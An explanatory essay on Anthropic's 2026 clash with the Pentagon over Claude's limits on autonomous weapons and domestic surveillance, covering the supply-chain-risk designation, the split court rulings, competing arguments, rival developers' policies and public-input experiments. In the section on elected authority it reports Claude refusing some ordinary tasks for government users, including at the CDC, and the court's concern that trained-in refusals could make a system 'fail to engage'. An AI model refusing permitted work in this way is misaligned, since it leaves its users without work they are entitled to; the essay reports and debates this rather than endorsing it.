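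Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential.

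On 26 February Amodei refused publicly, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

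### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. The laws define the phrase differently.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
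| Who heard the case | Judge Rita Lin, in a federal district court in California | Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition, because openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. Mondaq reports that the government conceded that Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from all business with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to buy AI elsewhere.

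Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion in the second case, and Neomi Rao joined it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word, like those around it in the statute, implies bad intent. Katsas held that a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse tasks, whatever the company's reasons. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

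Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her worry seems justified, because developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse something. On the majority's reading, almost any of them could qualify for that designation if the department decided it needed the refused function.

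The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The majority in Washington thought the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, while Lin thought the reason was the company's speech. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation gives some support to both views. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But a disagreement over terms alone would hardly explain why Hegseth tried to stop a military contractor from using Claude for work that had nothing to do with the military.

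On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against government contractors in general. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. As of 20 November, the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three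 major cases since 2018.

For now, the victory in California doesn't let Anthropic back into defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the second designation remains in force. Both courts decided what the government may do to a company that sets conditions on its product, not whether Claude should help to kill people.

### The case for elected authority

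The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, and Congress can cut off funding or change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could choose which lawful operations its products served, the makers of radios, fuel and satellites could each shape a country's defence policy without answering to its citizens. Voters would also find it harder to know whom to blame when an operation failed.

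This argument applies whether or not one likes the present company or the present government. Someone who is glad that Anthropic refused to supply autonomous weapons might object if a company refused to support the defence of an ally because its owner admired the invader.

Commanders also need tools that behave predictably. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. The department had two incidents in mind. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked another contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad,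 which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Even a company that never objects has some influence over a rescue if an officer has to wonder whether it will object partway through.

The evidence for this danger is weaker than the argument for it. Amodei confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The customer had promised to follow the contractual limits on Claude Gov, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model.

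But a company can shape a model before delivering it. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it. The majority pointed out that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. One refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that a model's training can obstruct legitimate government work, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon.

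### The case for a right to refuse

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. NDTV Profit reports that the company's limits covered broad types of use rather than decisions in the field. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic based part of its case on safety, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Similarly, an engineering firm that knows its bridge will hold ten tonnes may refuse to certify it for forty, even if the customer is a government and driving a forty-tonne lorry is legal. The customer can't force the firm to certify the bridge, though it can ignore the firm's advice and build its own.

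The argument about surveillance is different, because Claude might be very good at it. Anthropic said that AI allows Americans to be watched in ways that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can lawfully buy scattered records about a person, and software can now combine them for millions of people. The Pentagon can rightly answer that Congress should change the law if it is out of date, but a company that thinks the law has a dangerous gap isn't obliged to help anyone use that gap in the meantime.

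Both sides rely on the unpredictability of language models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. If a military headquarters sends a model 20,000 requests a day and the model wrongly refuses one in 10,000, the staff will face two unexpected refusals a day, perhaps at the worst moment. But if the army uses the same model to make 20,000 decisions a day about whether to fire, and it wrongly fires in one case in 10,000, there will be two wrongful attacks a day. Anyone alarmed by the refusals should be at least as alarmed by the attacks.

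The unpredictability of language models is also no reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government's remaining reason was its distrust of the company, which may justify buying from another company but is a poor reason to punish Anthropic's unrelated business.

Financial pressure also makes Anthropic's conscience less dependable. The company told the California court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so many more owners could now lose money because of its scruples. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit but doesn't require them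 to keep any particular limit.

### How much did they disagree about targeting?

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon said that all weapons targeting was illegitimate. Anthropic refused to supply Claude for weapons that kill without human involvement, mainly because it thought current models were too unreliable. It still allowed other military uses, which RedState says included weapons development. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

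Michael gave a different account on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software to develop weapons or manage a battlefield. This is hard to reconcile with the August ruling, which treats it as undisputed that Anthropic had reduced its demands to two. He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and its own policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. So it and Anthropic agreed that AI could help the military fight and that some uses were out of bounds. They disagreed about whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the law does. Someone who thinks that no machine should help choose whom to kill would say that Anthropic had conceded the main point before the dispute began.

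### What other developers allow

OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. Its general usage policy of October 2025 forbids weapons development, procurement and use, and requires OpenAI's approval for national security work. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives the government separate terms.

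Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language it published let the department use the models for all lawful purposes. The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since current policy doesn't require a human to approve every strike, this may rule out little. OpenAI replied to critics that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the department couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. OpenAI also kept control of its own safety systems and planned to involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed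 the arrangement as "safety theater", but he runs a rival company and wasn't a neutral judge.

Google has changed its position more completely. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then pledged not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In its current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. By December 2025 its Gemini model was available on GenAI.mil.

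Meta allows anyone to download its Llama models, under terms that prohibit military uses. In November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model without permission. Once an army can run a model on its own computers, the developer's terms have little effect if the army is willing to ignore them.

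These differences weaken the charge that Anthropic held a veto. A company can veto a use only if no other company will support it, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal may have changed who helps the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon does. A refusal matters more when several companies make it together, or when the refusing company's model is far ahead of the rest, though in the second case the worry about unelected power also becomes serious.

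### Can the public write the rules?

Developers could gain some democratic authority by asking the public how their models should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-known trial, *Collective Constitutional AI*, in 2023 (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024). They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, a website for large group discussions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

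The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, hateful or off the subject, then turned the most widely accepted ones into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The team trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and math tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less bias on all nine social categories in a standard test, including disability and physical appearance.

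So a company can use public opinions to build a working model without making the model worse. The trial is less encouraging as a way to settle disputes because of how it measured agreement. Polis sorted voters into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. Roughly, they multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. The following figures are invented.

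| Statement | Group A (80% of voters) | Group B (20% of voters) | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should tell the truth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| AI may help the army choose targets | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.29 |

An ordinary referendum would pass both statements easily, but this method would probably drop the second one. That protects a minority from rules it rejects. But dropping the permission isn't the same as adopting a ban, so somebody at the company would still have to decide what the model should do when the army asks for help. In the real trial, participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the constitution left such questions out.

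In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar trial, asking more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and set others aside. In both trials the participants were closer to advisers than to voters, because the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

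Public input could be more useful for advertising than for weapons, because users experience the effects of advertising rules themselves. A panel of users could spend a month seeing the advertisements that different rules produce, then say which they preferred. A panel of Americans asked about weapons targeting rules would mostly be judging effects on other people.

### People who cannot vote

Anthropic's two limits treat foreigners differently. The limit on surveillance protects Americans, while Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed intelligence work abroad. The limit on autonomous weapons mostly protects foreigners, since they are the most likely victims of an American weapon's mistakes, but they had no part in setting it. They had no part in setting the Pentagon's position either, because elections make a president answerable only to Americans.

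Courts haven't filled the gap. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed a policeman named Waleed and his relative Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam whose family said he had preached against al-Qaeda. The family sued, but in 2017 the D.C. Circuit refused to judge whether the strike was lawful, because it considered that a matter for the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the opinion, added separately that congressional oversight of such strikes was "a joke". The same court later ruled against Anthropic, but it did decide whether the government had treated the company lawfully.

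The philosopher Arash Abizadeh offers a narrower principle than Dahl's. He argues that a state owes everyone it coerces, including foreigners at its borders, a justification and a part in making the rules. Bombing people is about as coercive as anything a state can do, but it would be absurd to give an invading army a vote on whether the defenders may shoot. If people can lose their protection from attack by posing an unjust threat, they can presumably lose their say over that attack too, but civilians living near the target have done nothing to lose either.

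An army can't ask a town's residents to approve a strike in advance, since the enemy would hear of it. But before it adopts a targeting system, it could ask people from places with recent experience of air strikes which mistakes the system is likely to make. A Yemeni farmer may know better than a programmer in California why a group of armed men at a wedding isn't a military unit. The army could also keep records of what the software recommended and let independent investigators examine them after a complaint. These steps would give the people most at risk some influence over the rules and some chance of an answer afterwards, though not a vote.

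People outside the United States have more say over AI in advertising than over AI in weapons targeting. Many people who see advertisements in ChatGPT have no vote in American elections and no seat on OpenAI's board, but their own governments can regulate what OpenAI does in their countries, as the European Union already does. The government of a country that American forces are bombing can't set rules for the software that picks the targets.
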